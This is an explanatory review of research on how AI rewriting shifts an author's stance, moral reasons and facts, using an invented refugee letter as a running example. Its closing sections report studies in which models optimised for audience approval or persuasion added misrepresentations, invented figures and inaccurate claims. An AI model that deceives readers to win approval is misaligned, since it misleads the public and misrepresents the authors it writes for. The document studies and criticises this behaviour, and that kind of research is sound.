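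The researchers also added political viewpoints to the models' instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the push in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed, as expected. The scores therefore respond to opinion, even if they also respond to tone.

A change of tone can also alter what an author has committed to. In an invented example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, someone writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education. The AI's improved post urges readers to embrace AI and promises to "revolutionize education for every student". The AI has removed "might" and extended the claim to every student. The word expressed the author's degree of confidence, as "on balance" did in the refugee letter.

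### Writing from a stance and reading it back

Stance drift is a change in the position a text conveys, caused by an AI writing, rewriting or summarising it. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measured it with a two-step procedure that imitates one person using AI to write a message and another using AI to read it.

The researchers gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and told it which of five stances to take, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words without naming the stance. A new session of the same model, which had not seen the instruction, then read the text and chose which of the five stances the argument expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times per model for every stance on each of 112 propositions.

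They recorded the results for each proposition in a five-by-five table called a transition matrix. Here is an invented example for the proposition that the council should renew its refugee programme. Each row shows what happened to 100 arguments written from one stance.

| Stance given to the writer | Read as agree strongly | Read as agree | Read as neutral | Read as disagree | Read as disagree strongly |
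|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | **95** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 70 | **25** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 15 | **70** | 15 | 0 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 | **20** | 80 |
| Disagree strongly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | **90** |

The numbers in bold are counts of arguments that kept the writer's original stance after rewriting. They add up to 300 out of 500, or 0.60. Averaging this proportion over all the propositions gives the model's stance preservation rate. A model that always preserved the stance would score 1, and one that picked stances at random would score 0.2.

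None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard instructions. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.686, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest at 0.438. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, scored 0.593, so a newer model isn't always better at this.

The rate counts every mismatch equally, whether "agree" becomes "agree strongly" or "disagree". For GPT-5.4, nearly all the mismatches were changes in strength. It classified 78% of the "agree" arguments as "agree strongly" and 86% of the "disagree" arguments as "disagree strongly". Only 1.8% of all its arguments ended up on the opposite side, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The GPT-5.4 result therefore offers some reassurance to an author worried about a complete reversal, but not to one with a moderate position.

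### Asking the model to check itself

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the drift. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate changed by less than 0.02 when they shuffled the answer options, supplied worked examples or asked the model to check its answer.

They had more success with GPT-5.4. The rate rose from 0.593 to 0.613 when they asked the model to compare its draft with the required stance and its reading with the argument, and to 0.637 when they told it to make these comparisons as an impartial reviewer. The rate reached 0.775 when they also increased the model's reasoning effort, a setting that lets it work longer before answering.

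| Stance given to GPT-5.4 | Preserved with standard instructions | Preserved with impartial review and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.961 |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.722 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.607 |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.666 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.918 |
| Average | 0.593 | 0.775 |

Preservation improved most for the moderate stances but fell for "neutral". The review instruction alone had a mixed effect on "agree" arguments. Fewer came back as "agree strongly", but the share that came back on the opposite side rose from 8% to 25%. Adding more reasoning effort cut that share to 1%. The researchers never increased reasoning effort without the review instruction, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would have worked alone.

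### A label is not a letter

These figures probably overstate how often an AI would change the strength of the position in an existing letter, because the models in this study started from a label rather than an author's text. Conveying "agree" but not "agree strongly" in 100 words is hard, particularly when the instructions forbid naming the stance. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to write arguments under the same conditions, so nobody knows how well people would do.

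Some of the drift also comes from how a model reads the arguments. It may treat any one-sided argument as strong agreement, even if the writer would call it moderate. Liu and colleagues had a few people read the arguments on one proposition, and their answers suggest that both the writing and the reading contribute to the drift.

The writing step can go wrong on its own. When GPT-5.4 was told to agree that "The use of AI should be abandoned", it wrote an argument that begins "AI should not be abandoned". The proposition may be so extreme that the model treated "agree" as sharing the worries behind it but not its conclusion. Liu and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes mishandled negative wording, and that reversals were common with propositions about banning things.

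An AI that rewrites the refugee letter has much more to work from. The letter contains the phrase "on balance", an admitted drawback and a condition about teachers, and a careful model can keep all three. They make the letter moderate, but the medical summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied show how easily models drop such qualifications.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised their first draft after receiving expert feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' versions with the students' second drafts.

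Each model followed five instructions: revise the essay generally, make a minimal edit, correct the grammar, complete the essay, and expand it. The researchers ran each one with and without the expert's feedback.

One student concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's weighing and contradicts the conclusion. The model also deleted "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. An author who checked only whether the essay still opposed the cars could easily miss these changes.

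The example shows that a model asked to fix grammar can change an argument, but not how often this happens. Abdulhai and colleagues chose it as an illustration and don't report how many of the 86 conclusions changed. The model may also have been responding to the expert's feedback, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model given such feedback along with a request to correct the grammar has no clear instruction about which to follow.

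The students' own revisions are a useful comparison because they show what the students did with the same advice. They are an imperfect standard because people often ask for help with something they couldn't have written themselves, so a version that differs from their own revision could still say what they mean.

### Whether embeddings measure meaning or style

For broader evidence, Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each essay's embedding moved between drafts and plotted the movements in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a short way in varied directions. The models' revisions generally moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and often into an area that contained no human essays. The researchers take this as evidence that the models changed the meaning of the essays and made them more alike.

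However, a shared style could produce the same pattern. In their general revisions, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the first drafts and 57% to 90% more adjectives. Claude Haiku changed the essays least, but even its general revisions replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. If an embedding reflects formality as well as meaning, making 86 essays more formal would move them all in a similar direction, even if every argument stayed intact. Changing every essay's position to favor self-driving cars could do the same, so the plot is consistent with either explanation.

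Embedding distance can also miss serious changes. Inserting "not" into the refugee letter's recommendation reverses it but adds only one word, so the embedding might barely change. Claude Haiku also reversed the student's reason with only a few new words.

Embeddings can still be useful for studying positions. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared texts with human examples from each side, told their embedding models to focus on stance, and tested whether their classifiers identified the side correctly. Their results suggest that embeddings contain a good deal of information about stance. But the total distance between two drafts also reflects everything else that changed.

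Researchers could test how well the distance between two texts indicates a change in meaning by measuring pairs whose relation they already know. They might compare a letter with a formal paraphrase that keeps every commitment, and then with a copy that reverses one commitment. If the paraphrase were further from the letter than the altered copy was, a large distance would not be good evidence of altered meaning.

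The size of the shift also depended heavily on the instruction. The "minimal edit" instruction was misleadingly named, since its prompt was to "rewrite this essay" at about the same length. With one embedding model and no expert feedback, it shifted the essays by 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.240 for GPT-5-mini, while the grammar instruction shifted them by only 0.039 and 0.051. With a different embedding model, adding the expert's feedback roughly tripled the grammar instruction's effect, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini.

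An author who wants light corrections should therefore ask the AI to correct the grammar, without giving it any other advice. This usually seems to keep the text close to the original, but even if the average shift is small, the meaning of one sentence could still be reversed.

### Writing with a chatbot at hand

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 28 didn't use it or used it only lightly, for example to look for ideas or get feedback. The other 27 relied on it heavily to produce text. An AI model then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral.

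The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without the chatbot. This is a relative increase: if 30 in every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, for example, about 51 in every 100 essays by heavy users would be.

Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without AI. Their essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience.

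Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI essays failed to convey what their users actually thought. The study doesn't establish this, because participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing everyone who had access to the chatbot with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would also dilute the effect of heavy use. The researchers also didn't ask people for their views on money and happiness before they wrote, so they had no earlier position to compare with the essay.

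One participant in the lighter group did leave a record of an earlier draft, which told readers they could "clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness". After feedback from the chatbot, the finished essay called money "not strictly necessary" and ended by suggesting that the answer depends on the individual. The same text could have resulted whether the participant was persuaded that the question was harder than it looked or simply accepted a more cautious tone.

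### Why positions move in different directions

Findings on how AI changes a position seem to conflict. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AI made moderate arguments stronger, while in the essay experiment, heavy AI use was associated with neutrality. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit, the direction of the change depended on the topic.

The tasks were very different, however. Liu and colleagues told the model which side to argue, and a model given that instruction may leave out whatever complicates the case. The essay writers started from an open question, and chatbots often answer such questions by describing several views. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, GPT-4o-mini began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". The Twitter posts already contained an opinion, so the models could keep each post's position and still change how favourable the wording sounded.

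If this explanation is right, the risk depends partly on how the author words the request. "Write an argument for renewing the refugee programme" can encourage the AI to replace "on balance" with "plainly". If the author writes "Help me think about whether the council should renew it", the AI may leave the request for renewal out of the letter. Pasting in the finished letter and asking for a light edit should be safer than either, because the AI can follow the author's wording, but no study compared the three directly.

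A rewrite can also keep the author's position but change other parts of the argument. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a student supported self-driving cars but admitted four objections: they don't eliminate accidents, people need time to learn to use them, other industries would lose profit, and the cars sometimes can't make a decision. Asked for a general revision, GPT-5-mini kept the support but replaced the list with a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. A test that checked only which side the essay took would pass this revision, as it would Version B of the refugee letter.

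## Tests of whether rewriting preserves the author's moral reasons

A rewrite can keep a text's position but change its moral reasons. In Version B of the refugee letter, the AI changed the reason to suit a neighbour who cares about prosperity. But reasons might also change when an author only asks for a tidier text. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in ordinary requests.

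Twelve AI models revised, rewrote or continued tweets, Reddit posts and news texts from five datasets in which people had already labelled the moral foundations each text expressed. The basic prompt was simple, for example "Please, revise the following text", with an instruction to return only the result. ME2-BERT, a smaller model trained to recognise the five foundations, scored each text from 0 to 1 on every foundation before and after the change.

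### Intensity and order

Greco and colleagues compared the two sets of scores with two measures. The first, which they call vertical shift, is the average change in moral intensity. They adjust each score x before comparing:

adjusted score = x + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

The added part is close to 0 for low scores and close to 0.5 for high ones, and it rises steeply around a score of 0.5, where the researchers count a foundation as present. A foundation that appears or disappears therefore affects the result more than one that gets a little stronger. The measure is the average of the five changes in adjusted score and can range from −1.5 to 1.5.

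The second measure, horizontal shift, is the share of foundation pairs whose order by score reverses. Five foundations form ten pairs, and in each pair one foundation normally scores higher than the other.

Here is an invented example, for a letter that an AI has rewritten.

| Foundation | Score before | Score after | Adjusted before | Adjusted after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.97 | −0.31 |
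| Fairness | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.36 | −0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.28 | +0.92 |
| Authority | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Purity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The changes add up to zero, so the average intensity is the same. But loyalty has overtaken fairness and replaced care as the letter's main theme. This reverses two of the ten pairs, which gives a horizontal shift of 20%.

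The next table shows the lowest and highest averages among the 12 models. For the last two rows, the prompt also included an instruction to emphasise any moral dimension the models detected in the text.

| Task | Change in intensity | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 8% to 22% |
| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 12% to 25% |
| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 28% to 31% |
| Revise, with moral emphasis | 0.18 to 0.85 | 17% to 33% |
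| Rewrite, with moral emphasis | 0.19 to 0.72 | 19% to 33% |

Plain revising and rewriting hardly changed how moral the texts were overall, but they did change which moral foundations were most prominent. Continuing a text changed both, because the models usually strengthened the weaker foundations as well as the main one. An author who writes half a letter and asks an AI to finish it may therefore get moral reasons that had no basis in the first half.

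Asking for emphasis raised both measures for every model. An author who asks an AI to "make the moral case stronger" probably wants more of the same reason, but the models tended to add other reasons too. They also often added moral language despite an instruction to return a text unchanged if they found nothing moral in it.

Greco and colleagues also named a foundation that the text contained and asked the models to intensify or diminish it. When asked to intensify it, the models raised the average by 0.20 to 0.70. When asked to diminish it, they lowered the average by at most 0.21, and two of them raised it slightly. Toning down a reason seems harder for these models than emphasizing it.

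### How much the scores can show

A pair can reverse without a reader noticing any change. Suppose a letter appeals only to care and fairness, and its scores for loyalty, authority and purity are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. If rewriting turns these into 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, three of the ten pairs have reversed. That is more than any model's average for plain rewriting, yet the letter still appeals only to care and fairness.

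Some of the 8% to 25% is therefore probably noise. Human rewrites of the same texts would have helped show how much, but the study had none. Eleven of the 12 models reversed more pairs when rewriting than when revising. Heavier editing may change the moral reasons more, or it may only affect the classifier by introducing more new wording. The researchers found no foundation that the models systematically favoured.

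The choice of texts also limits how far anyone can trust the classifier. ME2-BERT's labels matched the human ones exactly for 10,490 of the 80,700 texts with a moral label, or about 13%. Greco and colleagues tested the models only on those texts and on an equal number that both the annotators and the classifier had judged non-moral. The scores for the originals are therefore reliable, but nobody labelled the rewritten texts by hand. *What Does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality* (2023) explains that such classifiers perform differently from one domain to another. A tweet that an AI has polished may no longer read much like a tweet, so the classifier may score it less accurately.

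Even a classifier that made no mistakes would miss other changes. One dataset distinguished equality from proportionality, but the researchers merged the two into fairness, so an AI could switch from one to the other without necessarily changing the fairness score. The classifier also doesn't score prosperity. In Version B, the scores for care and fairness would presumably fall and no other score would rise, so the AI would seem to have toned down the letter's morality when it had actually replaced those values with prosperity.

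The study is also limited by its models, which were open models from 2024 with fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Greco and colleagues did run a small check on GPT-4o with two of the datasets. It kept the original moral profile when it rewrote texts. When they asked for emphasis, it raised the intensity slightly in news and hardly at all in Reddit posts.

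To preserve an author's moral emphasis in news summaries, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, had models first identify the morally loaded words in an article and then keep them in the summary. This may suit reporting, where a journalist has chosen or quoted those words on purpose, but it is less useful for an argument. "People who fill our vacancies are owed safety" keeps "owed" and "safety" from the refugee letter but contradicts the letter's reason.

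### Counting the reasons

Another approach is to count an argument's reasons before and after rewriting. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) includes such a count among 57 measures of how AI models change student essays and very short arguments when trying to improve them. Most of these measures concern language, such as word length and sentence structure, but one classifier labelled each sentence as a main claim, a claim, a premise or none of these.

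In three successive drafts of one set of essays, the average number of premises fell by 4.9, 6.6 and 8.9 per text, while the number of ordinary claims changed by less than 0.2. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the models merged the students' premises rather than dropping them. The classifier counts sentences, so a sentence that combines two premises counts only once. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 merged sentences between five and eight times per essay and deleted less than one sentence on average.

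Even merging can change a reason. An AI might combine the refugee letter's duty and its cost into one sentence:

> At 40 pounds a year, safety for people fleeing danger is excellent value for every household.

The rewrite still mentions danger, safety and the price. But the author mentioned the price as a drawback, and the rewrite uses it as an argument in favour. It also replaces the duty with a claim about good value, which would be weaker if the price were 90 pounds.

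Huber and Niklaus also read a sample of the essays. In one, a student argued that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs. The model neither explained this weak reason nor removed it. Where students had cited sources, however, the model sometimes added invented ones, so the students' reasons then rested on evidence they had never seen.

The researchers conclude that the meaning of the texts doesn't change, but this goes beyond their evidence, since they acknowledge that their analysis leaves out content-based aspects. Two reviewers preferred the improved version 79% of the time, without knowing which one it was. An author will probably like the rewrite too, so liking it isn't evidence that the reasons are intact.

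### Systems that change the frame on purpose

In all these cases, the moral reasons changed as a side effect of rewriting. Other researchers have built systems meant to change how an argument appeals to people without changing its claim. Their designs depend on where they draw the line between appeal and claim.

In *ENTRUST*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) distinguished what words refer to from what they suggest. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people but suggest very different attitudes. They trained a model to replace partisan or frightening phrases with ones that inspire trust. The model wrote several versions of each sentence, and a second model picked the one with the best entailment score. One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second.

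The entailment step prevented some bad replacements. The system changed "soft power" to "military strength" without it, but to "diplomatic communication" when the step was included. People rated how well the meaning survived on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 without the step, 3.30 with it and 3.63 for human experts, so the step closed about half of the gap between the system and the experts.

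But some of the system's replacements introduce a moral judgement. It turned "marriage licenses" for gay couples into "legal marriage equality", which adds a reason for granting them. It also changed a memo justifying the government's "targeted killing" of people linked to terrorism into one justifying their "extrajudicial execution". Whether such killings are lawful is much of what people disagree about, so changing two words can commit the author to an answer.

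*The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that treats an argument's stance separately from its reasons. The system takes a topic, a stance and a set of moral foundations, and searches 400 million news articles for sentences that fit them. A classifier labels the moral foundation behind each sentence, and existing debating software assembles suitable sentences into an argument.

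The system's two arguments against globalisation take the same stance for very different reasons. The one written to appeal to loyalty, authority and purity is that globalisation weakens nation-states and old traditions. The one written to appeal to care and fairness is that it harms indigenous people and does not end gender inequality. Someone who accepted the first argument might want to restore the traditional family roles that someone who accepted the second might want to abolish.

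The system controlled the foundations only loosely. Its classifier scored 0.40 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers marked the moral passages in the finished arguments. Authority accounted for 47% of these passages in the arguments built for loyalty, authority and purity, but also for 35% in the arguments built for care and fairness. Three liberals and three conservatives then ranked the arguments. Both groups put the care and fairness versions first on average, but six people are too few to show much about what persuades conservatives.

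The Moral Debater started from a topic, so it had no author's reasons to preserve. Alshomary and colleagues hoped that such systems would show people who disagree a wider range of arguments. Changing the reasons is intended in that use, but it becomes a problem when a system starts from somebody's letter and sends out the result under their name.

### VISA: new justifications, same advice

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, rewrites an existing text under explicit rules about what may change. It is designed to adapt a chatbot's answers to the values of different users while preserving the information in them. It uses an older, ten-value version of Schwartz's scheme and scores each value from −1 (oppose) to 1 (promote).

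VISA works in three steps:

1. One model turns an instruction, such as a request for a more conservative answer, into a change in the ten scores.
2. A second model estimates the scores of the original answer and adds the change, which gives a target.
3. A third model, the rewriter, produces a new answer to fit the target.

The rewriter's prompt allows it to change adjectives and adverbs, put the points that suit the target values first, and change the reasons given for the advice so that they appeal to those values. It must not invent facts, delete key information or change the core advice. If the original advice is "Buy Stock A", the rewriter can't recommend a bond instead, but it can call the purchase a "smart ambition" for someone who values achievement, or a "calculated move" for someone who values security.

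Chen and colleagues had the rewriter produce eight versions of each answer, then trained it to make versions that scored above the group's average more likely. Each score had two parts. One, from 0 to 2, measured how well the version's values matched the target. The other, from 0 to 1, measured fidelity by checking entailment in both directions. The rewriter has added nothing if the original entails the new version, and it has left nothing out if the new version also entails the original.

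The table compares the trained rewriter, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, with other models that received only a prompt. The short prompt asked for a faithful rewrite, and the detailed prompt gave VISA's full rules. Higher is better in both columns, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Fidelity | Match with target values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.78 | 0.71 |
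| GPT-4o, detailed rules | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, short prompt | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with VISA | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The trained rewriter had the highest fidelity and matched the target values about as well as GPT-4o did. Gemini 3 Pro matched them best but lost much more of the original. Fidelity fell when GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro received the detailed rules, even though these forbid inventing or deleting facts. This may be because the models followed the same prompt's invitation to replace justifications, which a two-way entailment check should penalise.

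The figures need some caution because Chen and colleagues trained the rewriter on much the same fidelity score they later used to test it, an advantage the other models didn't have. Elsewhere in the paper, the fidelity of Qwen3-4B is 0.51 before training and 0.76 after. The researchers also counted a rewrite as a joint success if its values came close enough to the target and its fidelity was above 0.3, a low threshold. The trained Qwen3-4B met both conditions only half the time.

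Human evaluators preferred VISA's answers in 57% of comparisons. They also identified which values stood out in each answer. Identifying these values can show that the rewriter added the intended ones, but not whether it kept the original ones.

### Version B under VISA's rules

VISA's rules treat the recommendation and the facts as content, but treat a justification as presentation, like an adjective. Applying these rules to Version B of the refugee letter shows the effect of that choice.

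| VISA's rule | Version B |
|---|---|
| Keep the core advice | complies: the council should still renew for two years |
| Do not delete key information | breaks it: the price and the condition about teachers are gone |
| Do not invent facts | breaks it: the original never mentioned vacant jobs |
| Adjectives and adverbs may change | arguably permits "plainly" instead of "on balance" |
| Justifications may change | permits jobs instead of the duty to people in danger |

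So the rules reject Version B, and for good reasons. But they reject it for what it leaves out and for an unsupported fact, while the replaced value is no obstacle. A rewriter could repair the faults and still replace the value:

**Version C**

> The council should plainly renew its refugee programme for two years, as an investment in a prosperous town. The programme takes in people fleeing danger, including those who cannot work. It costs each household 40 pounds a year, and it works only if the school gets two more teachers.

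Version C gives the same advice and keeps every fact about the programme. It is much more honest than Version B because the neighbour learns the price and the condition. But Version C omits C2 (the duty) and C7 (the ranking of safety above savings), so the author now appears to support the programme for the sake of prosperity.

The original letter included people who cannot work because the town owes them safety. Version C still includes them, but a neighbour who accepts its argument about investment might well ask why. At the next renewal, that neighbour could propose leaving them out and quote the letter's own reason in support, because the reason given determines whom the argument covers.

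VISA's fidelity score is stricter than its rules here. It doesn't follow from the original letter that the programme is an investment in prosperity, or from Version C that anyone is owed safety, so strict entailment fails in both directions. But the score is a model's estimate of how far entailment holds across the whole text, so a rewrite that keeps most of the facts may still score well. In training, a better match to the target values can also offset a lower fidelity score. An author can't tell from a fidelity score of 0.87 whether the rewrite lost a turn of phrase or the reason they wrote the letter.

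In fairness to VISA, Chen and colleagues designed it for a chatbot's answers, not people's letters. A user who asks how to organise a working day wants advice that works, and may be glad to hear it in terms of their own values. The chatbot misrepresents no one, because it isn't passing on anyone's convictions. The user has also chosen the values, whereas the neighbour doesn't know that anyone chose reasons to suit them.

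Even with practical advice, though, people can learn something from the justification. Someone who buys Stock A on the advice that it is a "calculated move" expects it to be fairly safe and may sell in alarm at the first sharp fall, while someone who buys it on the same advice, justified as a "smart ambition", expects the risk and may hold on.

For a value message, it would make more sense to count the author's stated reasons and ranking as part of the core advice. The rewriter could then move them, reword them or add to them, but not replace them. Under that rule, Version C would fail because it leaves out the duty, while Version A would pass if the town had made its promise.

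## Training experiments: what happens when audience approval is the goal

Chen and colleagues trained VISA with a score that partly rewarded fidelity to the original text. A campaign or advertiser may care only whether readers approve. If a system scores versions of a letter by approval alone, a faithful version has no advantage over an unfaithful one that readers like just as much.

### How approval selects a version

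Such a system works in three steps:

1. A model writes several versions of a text.
2. Readers, or a model standing in for them, score each version.
3. The system sends out the version with the highest score, or trains the model on it so that similar versions become more likely next time.

Suppose readers like the neighbour each read one version of the refugee letter and then rate their support for renewal from 0 to 100. The ratings below are invented.

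| Text | Average support | Commitments kept, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Original letter | 50 | 7 |
| Version A (adds the town's promise) | 55 | 7 |
| Version B (jobs only) | 63 | 1 |
| Version C (investment, with price and condition) | 58 | 4 |

The system picks Version B. Its readers never saw the original, so they couldn't mark it down for dropping the duty, the price or the condition about teachers.

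The score isn't biased against fidelity. If these readers had cared more about promises than about jobs, Version A would have won with all seven commitments intact. But choosing the winning version keeps any unfaithful changes in it, whether they helped it win or made no difference.

Choosing from many drafts can also make a rare change common. Suppose one draft in ten replaces the author's reason, and readers prefer those drafts to all the others. If the system writes 12 drafts and sends the one readers prefer, it would send a letter with the wrong reason about 72% of the time, since the chance that at least one draft replaces the reason is 1 − 0.9¹². Training on the chosen drafts would then make such replacements more frequent.

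### Selling products, candidates and news

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win audience approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

The audience was another model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages based on the same source, commented on them and chose one.

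El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the message that lost the vote and trained the model on the winner, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, was

−log p(winning message | source)

The training loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the winning message when given that source. The loss doesn't measure whether the message agrees with the source. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each character would say about the messages.

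After training with text feedback, Qwen's messages beat those of the untrained Qwen in 50.5% of sales contests, 53.0% of elections and 57.5% of social media contests. The figures for Llama were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. The next table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after this training.

| Task | Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
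| Sales | misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | figures not in the source | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections | populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media | figures not in the source | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media | encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, as they did under rejection fine-tuning. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the death toll of a bombing from the article's "at least 78" to 80.

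Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 14.0% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% gain, and with that method misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

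### How the researchers detected misrepresentation

El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. For speeches and posts, the question was whether the message introduced any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. This is a clear but narrow test of fidelity, since it catches a changed death toll but misses an invented promise with no number in it. For sales pitches, the question was whether the text recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct, which only indirectly tests whether a pitch matches its product description.

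To test these checks, the researchers labelled 20 examples for each of the five problems by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them on 18 of 20 for every problem except unsafe encouragement, where it agreed on 16. That is good agreement, but about ten clean examples per problem can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which is as high as some of the rates in the table. The results also varied when GPT-4o repeated the same check. For Qwen's sales pitches after text feedback, three runs gave 0.98%, 1.46% and 1.37%, and the lowest of these matched one of the runs on the untrained model's pitches.

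El and Zou did not train a comparison model without regard to approval, so some of the increase might come from training a model on any of its own writing. Training a copy on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much approval contributed.

### Simulated readers and real ones

The simulated audience may reward things that real people wouldn't. A character played by GPT-4o-mini doesn't spend money or use the product, and may simply prefer the way another AI model writes. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

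They therefore repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models won at least as often on average as with the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in speeches rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. But invented figures in speeches didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. So models can gain approval without every kind of misrepresentation increasing, and which kinds increase depends partly on the audience.

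El and Zou also tested sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The evidence is a little weaker than the number of choices suggests, because the same people made many of them. The participants also weren't buying anything, and El and Zou ran no such test for speeches or posts. Still, the result suggests that the gain in approval wasn't limited to GPT-4o-mini.

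### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used reactions from real people. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Other models then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. As in the selection procedure described above, the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

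The researchers also checked the models' factual claims, using a version of GPT-4o with web search. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted effect (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
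| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Training open models on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.89 |
| Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information | −0.73, possibly chance | −2.51 |

Telling models to use facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies, also made some of them less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one study, and 72% and 82% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. These conversations also contained more claims (22.1, compared with 5.6), so a participant would have seen six or seven inaccurate claims rather than about one.

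The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling a model to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Apparently the models persuaded people by making many claims, and more of those claims were wrong. An unfaithful change can therefore spread even if it doesn't increase approval, as long as it accompanies something that does. If readers prefer short letters, for example, an AI trained on their choices might leave out the 40 pounds to keep the letter short, even if no reader objected to the price.

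### From false facts to altered values

None of these studies measured whether training for approval would replace an author's value. Hackenburg and colleagues checked claims against the web, not against a text the speaker was supposed to represent. If the town has vacancies, every sentence in Version B could pass their check. An AI could also fail the check by getting the price wrong, while leaving the author's duty and ranking intact.

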